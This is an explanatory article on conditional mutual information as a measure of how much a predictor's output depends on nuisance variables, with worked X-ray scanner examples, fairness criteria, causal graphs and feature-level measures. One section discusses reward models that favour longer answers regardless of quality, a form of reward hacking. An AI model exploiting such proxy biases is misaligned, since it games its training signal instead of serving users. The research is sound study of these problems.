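# Conditional mutual information as a measure of a predictor's dependence on nuisance variables, and its limits

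## What does it mean to measure a predictor's dependence on a nuisance variable?

In information theory, conditional mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another when you already know a third. Machine-learning researchers use it to measure how strongly the output Ŷ of a predictor (any model that maps an input to a score, a class or a reward) is associated with a nuisance variable N. A nuisance variable is a property of the input that should make no difference to the output, such as the scanner that took an X-ray or the length of an answer. The variables that the output should depend on are the task variables, T. Many datasets record only the correct label Y, in which case T = Y. The measure is I(Ŷ; N | T), in bits.

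Fairness research uses the same quantity, replacing N with a protected attribute such as sex. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses it to measure how much a classifier violates separation, the requirement that its output be independent of the attribute given the true label.

### Two scanners

Suppose that half the patients in a set of chest X-rays have a lung disease (Y = 1) and half do not (Y = 0). The images come from two machines. Scanner 1 took 90% of the images of diseased patients and scanner 0 took 90% of the images of healthy ones, so the scanner number N agrees with the label in 90% of cases. Predictor A reads a real sign of the disease in the lung. The sign is right 90% of the time, and for patients with the same label its errors have nothing to do with the scanner. Predictor B ignores the lung and reports the scanner number, which it gets from a marker in the corner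 of the image. With 2,000 images, the counts come out like this:

| Group | Images | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, scanner 1 | 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Diseased, scanner 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Healthy, scanner 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy, scanner 0 | 900 | 90 | 0 |

Adding up the rows for each label gives the same totals for both predictors. Each flags 900 of the 1,000 diseased patients and 100 of the 1,000 healthy ones, so they have the same accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and any other metric computed from outputs and labels alone. Yet if the hospital stopped using scanner 0, B would flag every patient and be right half the time, while A would still be right 90% of the time. The difference appears only when comparing the two scanners within a label. Among diseased patients, A flags 90% from either scanner, while B flags all of those from scanner 1 and none from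 scanner 0. Conditional mutual information summarizes this comparison in one number.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with finitely many values,

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has none. Someone who asks yes-or-no questions about X in the best possible order will need, on average, between H(X) and H(X) + 1 of them to find its value. When X has just two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula reduces to the binary entropy, h(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The value that matters for the scanners is h(0.1) = 0.469. Even a 90:10 split leaves almost half a bit of uncertainty.

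Conditional entropy, H(X | Z), is the average uncertainty that remains in X once Z is known. It is calculated by averaging the entropy of X within each value of Z, weighted by how common that value is. The scanner number N has an entropy of 1 bit because each scanner took half of the images. Within each label Y, one scanner took 90% of the images and the other took 10%, so H(N | Y) = 0.469 bits.

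Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

The label and the scanner therefore share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of mutual information. The label and the output also share 0.531 bits for both A and B, because each output agrees with the label in 90% of cases.

An equivalent definition of mutual information uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and makes some later facts easier to see. The divergence between two distributions P and Q is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]. It is the average number of extra bits per case needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Z and the product of their separate distributions, which is the joint distribution they would have if they were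 independent.

B's output is the scanner number, so its plain mutual information with the scanner, I(Ŷ; N), is the full 1 bit. A's output agrees with the scanner number when both match the label or both differ from it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. I(Ŷ; N) is therefore 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits for A, even though A makes no use of the scanner. This association arises entirely because A's output and the scanner number are both correlated with the label.

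### Conditional mutual information

To take the label's contribution out, compute the mutual information separately within each value of the task variables and average the results:

I(Ŷ; N | T) = Σ p(t) Σ p(ŷ, n | t) log₂ [ p(ŷ, n | t) / ( p(ŷ | t) p(n | t) ) ].

The outer sum runs over the values t of the task variables and the inner one over all pairs of an output ŷ and a nuisance value n. Each inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the joint distribution of output and nuisance at that t and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated at that t. (In this notation a semicolon separates the two things under comparison, a comma joins variables into one, and whatever stands after the bar is given.)

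Take the diseased patients, Y = 1. For predictor A the four combinations of output and scanner have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. These are exactly the products of the separate probabilities, 0.9 × 0.9 and so on, so every ratio inside the logarithm is 1 and every term is zero. For predictor B only two combinations occur. Output 1 from scanner 1 has probability 0.9, where unrelated variables would give 0.81; output 0 from scanner 0 has probability 0.1, where they would give 0.01. The sum is

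0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.81) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.01) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

By symmetry, the figures are the same for healthy patients. So I(Ŷ; N | Y) is 0 for A and 0.469 bits for B, and it distinguishes the two predictors even though accuracy does not.

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm, which most machine-learning software uses, gives nats. One bit is 0.693 nats, so B's 0.469 bits is 0.325 nats. A comparison between two papers can be wrong simply because they report different units.

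A scores exactly zero because its output and the nuisance are conditionally independent given T. The measure is an average of divergences, none of which can be negative, so it is zero only if the divergence is zero at every value of T that occurs. This happens only when output and nuisance are unrelated at each of those values. The measure therefore detects association of any shape. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) contrasts this with partial correlation, which detects only linear or monotonic association. Suppose a predictor gives diseased patients a score of 0.6 when the image comes from scanner 0, and 0.3 or 0.9 with equal chance when it comes from scanner 1. The average score is the same for both scanners and the correlation between score and scanner is zero, yet anyone who sees the score can tell which scanner was used.

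The measure also has an upper bound. It can be written as H(N | T) − H(N | Ŷ, T), the uncertainty about the nuisance that the output removes. For a discrete nuisance, this cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, H(N | T). B reaches this bound because its output identifies the scanner with certainty.

Conditioning lowered the figure for both predictors, from 0.320 to 0 and from 1 to 0.469, but it can also raise it. *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (2026), a paper on measuring the effects of treatments, has to assume explicitly that conditioning does not raise the mutual information it studies. As an example of an increase, suppose the scanner is independent of the label, and a third predictor is right on every image from scanner 1 and wrong on every image from scanner 0. It flags half the patients on each machine, so I(Ŷ; N) = 0. But once a patient's label is known, the output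 determines the scanner, so I(Ŷ; N | Y) is 1 bit.

### Two identities

The chain rule splits the information that the output carries about a pair of variables:

I(Ŷ; (Y, N)) = I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; N | Y) = I(Ŷ; N) + I(Ŷ; Y | N).

Xu treats the two terms of the first split as utility and violation. Their sum is the total information the output contains about the label and the attribute. The figures for the scanners are as follows.

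| Bits | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| I(Ŷ; Y) | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| I(Ŷ; N) | 0.320 | 1 |
| I(Ŷ; N ∣ Y) | 0 | 0.469 |
| I(Ŷ; Y ∣ N) | 0.211 | 0 |
| I(Ŷ; (Y, N)) | 0.531 | 1 |

According to the fourth row, a doctor who already knows which scanner took the image still learns 0.211 bits about the disease from A but nothing from B.

The other identity, strictly an inequality, concerns processing. Suppose a model computes its output from an internal representation F and from nothing else. Then

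I(Ŷ; N | T) ≤ I(F; N | T).

This data-processing inequality follows from the chain rule. Given F, the output Ŷ adds no information about the nuisance N, so F and Ŷ together carry as much information about N as F does alone. Ŷ alone cannot carry more than the two together. Rounding a score to a yes or a no can thus lose information about the scanner but cannot add any. A reversible change, such as a switch from probabilities to log-odds, does not change the measure.

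### Causal graphs

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(Ŷ; N) = I(N; Ŷ), so it can't show which variables influence which. That requires a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, regardless of the directions in which the arrows point.

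Whether a path carries association depends on the variables in the middle and on which of them one conditions on, that is, holds constant. Association passes through M in a chain, X → M → Z, and also when M is a common cause, X ← M → Z. Conditioning on M blocks the path in both cases. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) uses the textbook example of a common cause, a gene that raises both the inclination to smoke and the risk of lung cancer. Because of this gene, smoking and cancer would be associated to some extent even if smoking were harmless. A path like this one, which begins with an arrow into the supposed cause, is called a back-door path.

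A collider, by contrast, is a variable with two causes on the path, such as M in X → M ← Z. It blocks the path by default, but conditioning on it, or on any of its effects, opens the path (*An introduction to Causal Modelling*, 2025). This can happen unintentionally, because selecting data is a form of conditioning. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only the excellent horror films do, genre and rating are associated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among films in general.

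If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent given the conditioned variables. If a path is open, they can be associated but need not be, because influences along two paths can cancel.

In the scanner example, suppose that people in an industrial district get the disease more often and that their local clinic owns scanner 1. District is then a common cause of label and scanner. Predictor A's output depends on the scanner only through the path N ← district → Y → sign → Ŷ. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, so the mutual information between output and scanner falls from 0.320 bits to zero. Predictor B's output is connected to the scanner by the path N → marker → Ŷ, which does not pass through the label, so 0.469 bits remain after conditioning. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*,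 use a graph of the same form to justify conditioning on the label when they measure bias in image classifiers. Whether conditioning on the label is right in other cases depends on the graph.

An intervention on N sets its value from outside, which removes every arrow into N and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Setting N to 1 is written do(N = 1). Sending all patients to scanner 1 is an intervention, but selecting the images in the archive that scanner 1 took is not. In the archive, A flags 82% of the images from scanner 1 and 18% of those from scanner 0. If the hospital sent everyone to either one of the scanners, A would flag 50%, because changing the scanner does not change who is ill. B flags 100% of the images from scanner 1 and 0% of those from scanner 0, both in the archive and under intervention.

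### Dependence and reliance

A predictor's dependence on a nuisance variable is easily confused with reliance on it. Dependence is a statistical association between the output and the nuisance in a given dataset. Reliance means that the output would change if the nuisance were different and the task content the same. I(Ŷ; N | T) measures dependence, since computing it requires only the joint distribution of Ŷ, N and T, not an intervention on any of them.

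Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if it does not rely on the nuisance, meaning that its output for each individual input is the same as it would have been for the version of that input with any other value of the nuisance. A is counterfactually invariant because none of its outputs would change if every patient were scanned again on the other machine, assuming the sign looks the same on both. All of B's outputs would change, so B is as far from invariant as a predictor can be.

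The measure ranks the predictors correctly in this example partly because of the data. If the scanner had agreed with the label in every case, B would have scored 0 bits with the same weights and the same behaviour on a second scan. The inference we can draw from a score also depends on the causal graph. For data in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes its signs in an X-ray, Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor's output must be independent of the nuisance given the label. If that graph is correct, B's 0.469 bits are evidence that it relies on the scanner. However, this conditional independence does not imply that a predictor is invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences limits how often a change in the nuisance would change a yes-or-no output.

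With real datasets, we can usually measure only the dependence. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical Quantification of Confounding Bias in Predictive Modelling*, trained a model to predict autism diagnoses from brain scans pooled from many imaging centres. The centre accounted for 1.9% of the variance in the diagnoses but 16.9% of the variance in the model's predictions, more than the 12.6% that the diagnosis accounted for. A test of the association between prediction and centre given the diagnosis gave p < 0.0001. This looks much like predictor B. But centres may differ in whom they recruit as well as in their machines, so to establish reliance we would need to know what the model predicts for the same person at another centre.

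Changed inputs are easier to produce for text, and some recent methods test first for dependence and then for the effect of changing the input. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers for shortcuts based on surface cues. Its first stage takes training examples that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one usually paired with it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. On the X-rays, this would mean comparing healthy patients across the two scanners, where A flags 10% from each and B flags 100% from one and 0% from the other. Only cues that pass this stage go on to the second, which generates counterfactual texts. *UNMASK* calls the first stage a screen for spurious reliance, but in the terms used here it screens for dependence. A cue that affects the classifier without leaving an association in those training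 examples will therefore never reach the second stage, which could detect its effect.

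## Why hold the task variables fixed, and which ones?

Predictor A's output shares 0.320 bits with the scanner number only because both are correlated with the label. The better a predictor detects the disease, the stronger this association becomes. If the sign in the lung were right every time instead of 90% of the time, I(Ŷ; N) would rise to 0.531 bits, which is what the label shares with the scanner number. If the sign were worthless, I(Ŷ; N) would fall to zero. Choosing the version of A with the lowest I(Ŷ; N) would therefore select the worthless one, even though I(Ŷ; N | Y) is zero for all three.

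Fairness researchers encountered the same problem with protected attributes. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, point out that when the true label is correlated with the attribute, even a perfect predictor fails a requirement that outputs be independent of the attribute. They instead require independence given the label, which a perfect predictor satisfies.

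*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this argument for image classifiers. In its model, a signal in the image determines the label, and the way people collected the training images ties an irrelevant feature to that signal. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to skin lesions they suspect are malignant, so scales turn up more often in images of cancer. An ideal classifier recovers the signal and gets every label right. If all the relationships are linear, its output is correlated with the scale overall but not once the label is fixed. The overall correlation grows as the link between the signal and the label gets stronger, so training a classifier to reduce that correlation pushes it away from the signal. The drop in performance can be small. Reimers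 and colleagues cite an age classifier whose score on unbiased test data fell from 0.789 to 0.781 after such training.

### Three fairness criteria in bits

I(Ŷ; N | Y) belongs to a family of three quantities, which Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use to measure how far a classifier violates three common definitions of fairness:

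- Statistical parity (or demographic parity) requires the output to have the same distribution for every value of the nuisance. The violation is I(N; Ŷ).
- Equalized odds, another name for separation, requires the same thing within each label. The violation is I(N; Ŷ | Y).
- Predictive parity (or sufficiency) requires a given output to mean the same thing whatever the nuisance. The violation is I(N; Y | Ŷ).

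Surprisingly, A violates predictive parity even though it reads the lung, while B satisfies it by reading the scanner. Of the images that A flags, 810 out of 820 from scanner 1 show real disease, but only 90 out of 180 from scanner 0 do. A doctor should therefore trust A's flags far more when they come from scanner 1, and A's violation is 0.211 bits. B's violation is zero because every image it flags comes from scanner 1, so there are no flagged images from scanner 0 to compare.

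The chain rule connects the three. There are two ways to split the information that the output and the label together carry about the nuisance, depending on which of them comes first:

I(N; (Ŷ, Y)) = I(N; Ŷ) + I(N; Y | Ŷ)

I(N; (Ŷ, Y)) = I(N; Y) + I(N; Ŷ | Y).

The left-hand sides are the same, so

I(N; Ŷ) + I(N; Y | Ŷ) = I(N; Y) + I(N; Ŷ | Y).

The violations of statistical parity and predictive parity therefore add up to the violation of equalized odds plus the information that the label shares with the nuisance. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, call this last term the legacy term, because it depends on the dataset and not on the predictor. The table gives all four terms for A, B, a predictor that is always right, and one that gives the same output for every image.

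| Bits | A | B | Always right | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(N; Ŷ), statistical parity | 0.320 | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| I(N; Y ∣ Ŷ), predictive parity | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| I(N; Y), legacy | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| I(N; Ŷ ∣ Y), equalized odds | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |

In each column, the first two rows add up to the same total as the last two: 0.320 + 0.211 = 0.531 + 0 for A, and 1 + 0 = 0.531 + 0.469 for B.

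Statistical parity and predictive parity can therefore hold together only if the label and the nuisance are independent, because the legacy term must be zero when both violations are zero.

When there are two labels and their proportions differ between scanners, a predictor can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if it is useless for diagnosis. Equalized odds requires the predictor to flag the same share of diseased patients on both scanners, and the same share of healthy ones. Statistical parity requires the overall flag rates to match as well. Since 90% of scanner 1's patients are diseased and only 10% of scanner 0's, both requirements can hold only if the predictor flags diseased and healthy patients equally often.

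Equalized odds and predictive parity both hold for a perfect predictor. With yes-or-no outputs and a label that is more common in one group than in the other, no predictor that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong can satisfy both. A, for example, has the same error rates on both scanners, so its flags are less trustworthy on the scanner with fewer diseased patients. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, centered on this conflict. As Hertweck and Räz recount, the news organization ProPublica correctly found that COMPAS violated a version of equalized odds, and accused it of racial bias for that reason. The developer replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants, which is a version of predictive parity.

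These results concern criteria that are satisfied exactly. When Hertweck and Räz trained classifiers on three standard datasets, penalizing violations of statistical parity also reduced violations of equalized odds, and vice versa. They did not find this effect between equalized odds and predictive parity. If a predictor meets equalized odds exactly, its violations of statistical parity and predictive parity must add up to the legacy term, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. Hamman and Dutta saw this in a network that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, on a dataset where income and gender share 0.037 bits of information. When they penalized all three violations, those of statistical parity and equalized odds fell to zero (to three decimal places), and the violation of predictive parity was the full 0.037 bits.

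### Which independence an invariant predictor must show

Which of the three quantities should be zero depends on how the data arose, not on the identity. Veitch and colleagues start from a counterfactually invariant predictor, which can use only the part of the input that the nuisance does not affect. The causal graph then shows whether any open path connects that part to the nuisance, and whether conditioning on the label blocks it. Their theorem covers three situations.

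In the first case, the label causes the input. Suppose a model infers a film's star rating from the text of a review, and genre is the nuisance. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Rating and genre may also be linked because fans of romantic comedies may rate every film higher than horror fans do. The part of the wording that genre doesn't affect is then connected to genre by a path that runs through the rating and the type of fan. Conditioning on the rating blocks this path, so an invariant predictor must have I(Ŷ; N | Y) = 0, as in the X-ray example.

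In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) used this kind of prediction to check a correction for age. They trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from phone motion-sensor data. Both the disease and age change how people walk, so the researchers tried to remove the effect of age from the sensor features. If the correction had worked, the classifier's score would have been independent of age given the diagnosis. It was not, so the correction had failed.

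The answer changes when the input causes the label. Suppose a model predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful, and the nuisance is whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the votes. Suppose also that book reviews tend to be more positive and that people who buy books vote more readily. The type of product is then a common cause, or confounder, of sentiment and votes, and the path is

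useful content → votes ← type of product → sentiment.

The votes are a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on them. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy the unconditional requirement, I(Ŷ; N) = 0. Conditioning on the label would open the path, and the predictor could then get a positive score even if it did not rely on sentiment.

Selection reverses the answer again. Suppose there is no confounder, but the archive keeps a review only if it is positive or has many helpful votes. All the negative reviews in it then have many votes, and the path is

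useful content → votes → kept ← sentiment.

The dataset contains only reviews that were kept, so the path through the collider is already open. Conditioning on the votes blocks that path, and the right requirement is again I(Ŷ; N | Y) = 0. That is correct only if the link between nuisance and label is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious. If enthusiastic reviewers also write more detailed reviews, and detail wins votes, then sentiment and useful content both influence the votes, and conditioning on the votes opens a path between them.

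The theorem also assumes that the nuisance has no other link with the part of the input it does not affect. Book reviews, for instance, discuss different subjects from shoe reviews, so product type may connect subject and sentiment directly. Veitch and colleagues name this as their main limitation. When such a link exists, enforcing independence would discard more information than necessary. Even where the assumptions hold, the independence condition is necessary but not sufficient.

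To test whether the choice matters in practice, they trained text classifiers with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the two values of the nuisance, either overall or within each label. In one experiment, the label was a review's score, and they encoded the nuisance by altering the spelling of "the" and "a". The label causes the text here, so by the theorem, the penalty should be applied within labels. With that penalty, changing the nuisance flipped as few as 1.4% of the predictions, compared with at least 2.8% under the overall penalty. In another experiment where the label causes the text, the model predicted from a review whether a product was tagged as clothing, and the nuisance was the review's sentiment. The overall penalty made this model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than training with no penalty did.

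Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended the theorem to predictive parity and to errors in the recorded label. Suppose race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits one. The recorded label is a collider between the actual offence and race, and the matching criterion is statistical parity. The criterion is equalized odds if the label and the nuisance both affect who enters the dataset. It is predictive parity if the inputs and the nuisance both affect who enters, as when a bank has repayment records only for people who chose to borrow from it. Anthis and Veitch simulated each situation and built a counterfactually fair predictor for it. The table shows how much each predictor's results differed between the two groups, as differences in rates, not in bits.

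| Source of the link | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the label | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching criterion is near zero. In two of the three situations, a test of I(Ŷ; N | Y) would penalize a predictor that does not rely on the nuisance.

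*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) goes further and argues that separation is useful only in esoteric scenarios and counterproductive in most. This claim is too strong for medical images or film reviews, where the label causes the input, but more plausible for loans, hiring and criminal justice, where a model usually predicts a later outcome from earlier characteristics. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) compared these criteria as training objectives for models that must work on data from new sources. They found that none is best for every way data can arise.

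### The label alone or the full task content

So far T has been the label, which is often a coarse summary of what the output should depend on. Suppose scanner 1 is in an emergency department, and its diseased patients have more severe disease than those scanned elsewhere. A predictor that scores severity correctly will give them higher scores, so I(Ŷ; N | Y) will be positive. If severity accounts for the whole difference, I(Ŷ; N | T) falls to zero once T includes severity as well as the label.

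An example from *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of task variables can change the measure. A model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, and its only input is whether their degree is in mathematics or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of the men studied mathematics and 80% of the women studied statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. With equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information between test result and gender is only about 0.0001 bits. But any output that differs between the two degrees reveals the degree, so if T contains only the test result Y, the measure is I(Ŷ; N | Y) = 0.278 bits. Ashurst and colleagues interpret a violation of equalized odds as dependence that the model has added to what was in the labels, and here the model has added nearly all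 of the dependence. If T also includes the degree, the measure is exactly zero, because the output never varies among people with the same degree.

Whether 0.278 or zero is the right answer depends on whether the degree is a legitimate basis for the prediction. Fairness research handles this choice with conditional demographic parity, which requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute given a set of legitimate factors. Anthis and Veitch show that this criterion matches counterfactual fairness when holding those factors fixed leaves no open path between the attribute and the part of the input that the attribute does not affect.

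Adding variables to T does not always improve the measure. If T included the marker in the corner of the X-ray, predictor B would score zero, because the marker identifies the scanner. T should include the variables that ought to determine the output and exclude any that merely transmit the nuisance.

When the relevant content is a matter of degree, a graded judgment can replace the label. *Penalizing Length* (2025) studies models that estimate the quality of machine translations. It compares translations of different lengths that human assessors gave the same quality rating. A model without length bias should give them the same score on average.

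### Is length a nuisance?

Length is harder to classify in reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its further training. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, labelled with the one people preferred. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats length as a pure nuisance and defines length bias as a preference for longer answers whatever their quality. In its test set, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. If the order within each pair is random, knowing which answer is longer gives only 0.019 bits of information about which one people preferred. A model that always picked the longer answer would have an I(Ŷ; N | Y) of 0.981 bits.

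Their method trains the reward to be uncorrelated with length. It made the model less accurate when the preferred answer was longer, more accurate when it was shorter, and slightly less accurate overall. They conclude that the model had stopped using a shortcut. It may have, but if people prefer some longer answers because they contain more information, part of the lost accuracy came from discarding legitimate information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images, notes that more informative answers are usually longer.

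*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' theory to reward models. In its causal graph, the answer causes the preference, so an invariant reward must be independent of length without any conditioning. The paper also tests a version that enforces independence separately among the preferred and the rejected answers, which amounts to conditioning on the label. Neither version distinguishes padding from substance. A longer answer has room for a detailed explanation, which is a reason to prefer it, but an invariant predictor must ignore features affected by length even if they are useful in every dataset. Wang and colleagues also remark that it is hard to turn an answer of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50 with everything else the same.

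*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical definition. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once you know the prompt and all the other features on a list. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on the list. Length may be spurious if the list includes completeness, but if it does not, length stands in for completeness and counts as relevant. They acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are causally relevant. They also found that training a small language model with a penalty on length made its answers shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Its confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained it without the penalty.

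An analyst can estimate from data how strongly the reward depends on length at a given level of correctness or completeness, but has to decide which of these to hold fixed. If T contains only correctness, a preference for fuller answers counts against the reward model, whereas adding completeness to T means that only a preference for padding does. Veitch and colleagues also leave the analyst to judge, for each application, whether an association is spurious.

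Whether a variable is a nuisance or part of the task can even differ from one input to the next. A person's sex is part of the task in a question about cancer screening but a nuisance in one about a rental contract. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct answer, following a policy they had developed with domain experts. They trained their model to respond consistently only on the pairs where it should not.

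## Should the measure be taken on the model's output or on its internal representation?

Most classifiers reach an answer in three stages. The network turns the input into a representation F, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A last layer turns F into a score, such as a probability of disease, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. An analyst can measure nuisance information at any of the three. The score depends on the input only through F, and the decision only through the score, so the data-processing inequality applies twice:

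I(decision; N | T) ≤ I(score; N | T) ≤ I(F; N | T).

The chain rule gives the size of each drop. Since F determines the score,

I(F; N | T) = I(score; N | T) + I(F; N | score, T).

The last term is the nuisance information that the last layer discards. The same equation gives the nuisance information that the threshold discards when the score replaces F and the decision replaces the score. Both equations require F to contain every input to the last layer. If a model passes the patient's age directly to the last layer, F must include age.

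Suppose three predictors share the same two features for each X-ray, the sign in the lung and the scanner number. A's last layer uses only the sign, and B's uses only the scanner number. C adds the two features to get a score of 0, 1 or 2, and flags any image that scores at least 1. C flags 990 of the 1,000 diseased patients and 190 of the 1,000 healthy ones, so it is right 90% of the time, as are A and B.

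| Bits, given the label | Representation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| C | 0.469 | 0.289 | 0.157 |

Measuring only the representation would not distinguish the three. If the representation's value had been zero, all the other entries would have been zero too, whatever the last layer did. A positive value gives only an upper bound on the others.

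### The case for the representation

Seo and colleagues argue for measuring the representation. Their measure, Cobias, is I(F; Z | Y), where Z is their symbol for the nuisance, and they estimate it with a neural network trained for the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify hair colour in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos, with gender as the nuisance. They then froze the features and retuned only the last layer, on data resampled to balance the hair colours. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender rose by 19 percentage points, and average accuracy across the groups rose by 8. Cobias could not have changed, because the features were frozen. Seo and colleagues conclude that adjusting a model's last layer can produce a high fairness score while its features remain biased.

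How much that matters depends on how the features are used next. If a hospital trains a new last layer on them to detect a second disease, that layer can use any information F contains about the scanner. Testing the original output gives no upper bound on how much of that information will appear in the new output.

Where the measure is taken also matters when it is used as a training penalty. With no penalty, worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 53.2%. It rose to 62.7% with a penalty on the output, I(Ŷ; Z | Y), and to 67.4% with a penalty on the features, I(F; Z | Y). For pale skin, the three figures were 59.6%, 60.8% and 68.7%. The feature penalty also lowered Cobias more, but Cobias is what that penalty minimizes, so the accuracies are better evidence.

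### Better behaviour from the same features

Other results in the same paper count against using Cobias to judge how a model behaves. Seo and colleagues also tried Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently does worst on. These are their results for hair colour:

| Training | Cobias | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% |
| Ordinary, with feature penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% |
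| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% |
| Group DRO, with feature penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% |

Group DRO cut the error rate in the worst group by more than half, from 46.8% to 22.4%, while Cobias fell by only 6%. The paper's equal-opportunity gap between men and women, computed from the outputs, fell from 0.48 to 0.17. Anyone choosing between the second and third rows by Cobias would pick the model with the higher error rate in its worst group.

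The feature penalty lowered Cobias by 74% under ordinary training and by 89% under Group DRO, and raised worst-group accuracy by 14.2 and 7.8 points, respectively. A last layer cannot misuse information that the features lack. But lower Cobias does not always come with higher worst-group accuracy. When Seo and colleagues doubled the weight of the penalty under ordinary training, Cobias fell from 0.111 to 0.046, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 65.6%. On a set of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the feature penalty and Group DRO reached almost the same worst-group accuracy (72.2% and 72.4%), but their Cobias scores were 0.107 and 0.376.

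Seo and colleagues suggest that Group DRO may have changed how the last layer weights gender-related features instead of removing them. Two other 2022 papers support this. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* found that networks trained on biased data learn both the relevant and the spurious features, and that errors on minority groups can arise because the last layer gives the spurious ones too much weight. Retraining that layer on a small dataset without the spurious correlation corrected much of the problem. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* applied this retraining to features from ordinary training and from Group DRO, and the two gave similar results. The paper attributes most of Group DRO's advantage to better weighting in the last layer.

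The numbers in all three papers are dated. Seo and colleagues, for example, used ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards. But the same pattern has appeared in later work. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), using data in which stroke thickness matched the digit class 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on data in which this match was reversed 95% of the time. Oversampling the rare combinations during training raised accuracy on the reversed test from 79.3% to 88.4%. A separate classifier could still use the digit features to tell thick strokes from thin ones with 70.6% accuracy, compared with 69.8% before oversampling and 50% for guessing. A penalty on the statistical dependence between the digit features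 and the thickness features lowered that figure to 57.8%, but accuracy on the reversed test was 87.1%, slightly worse than with oversampling.

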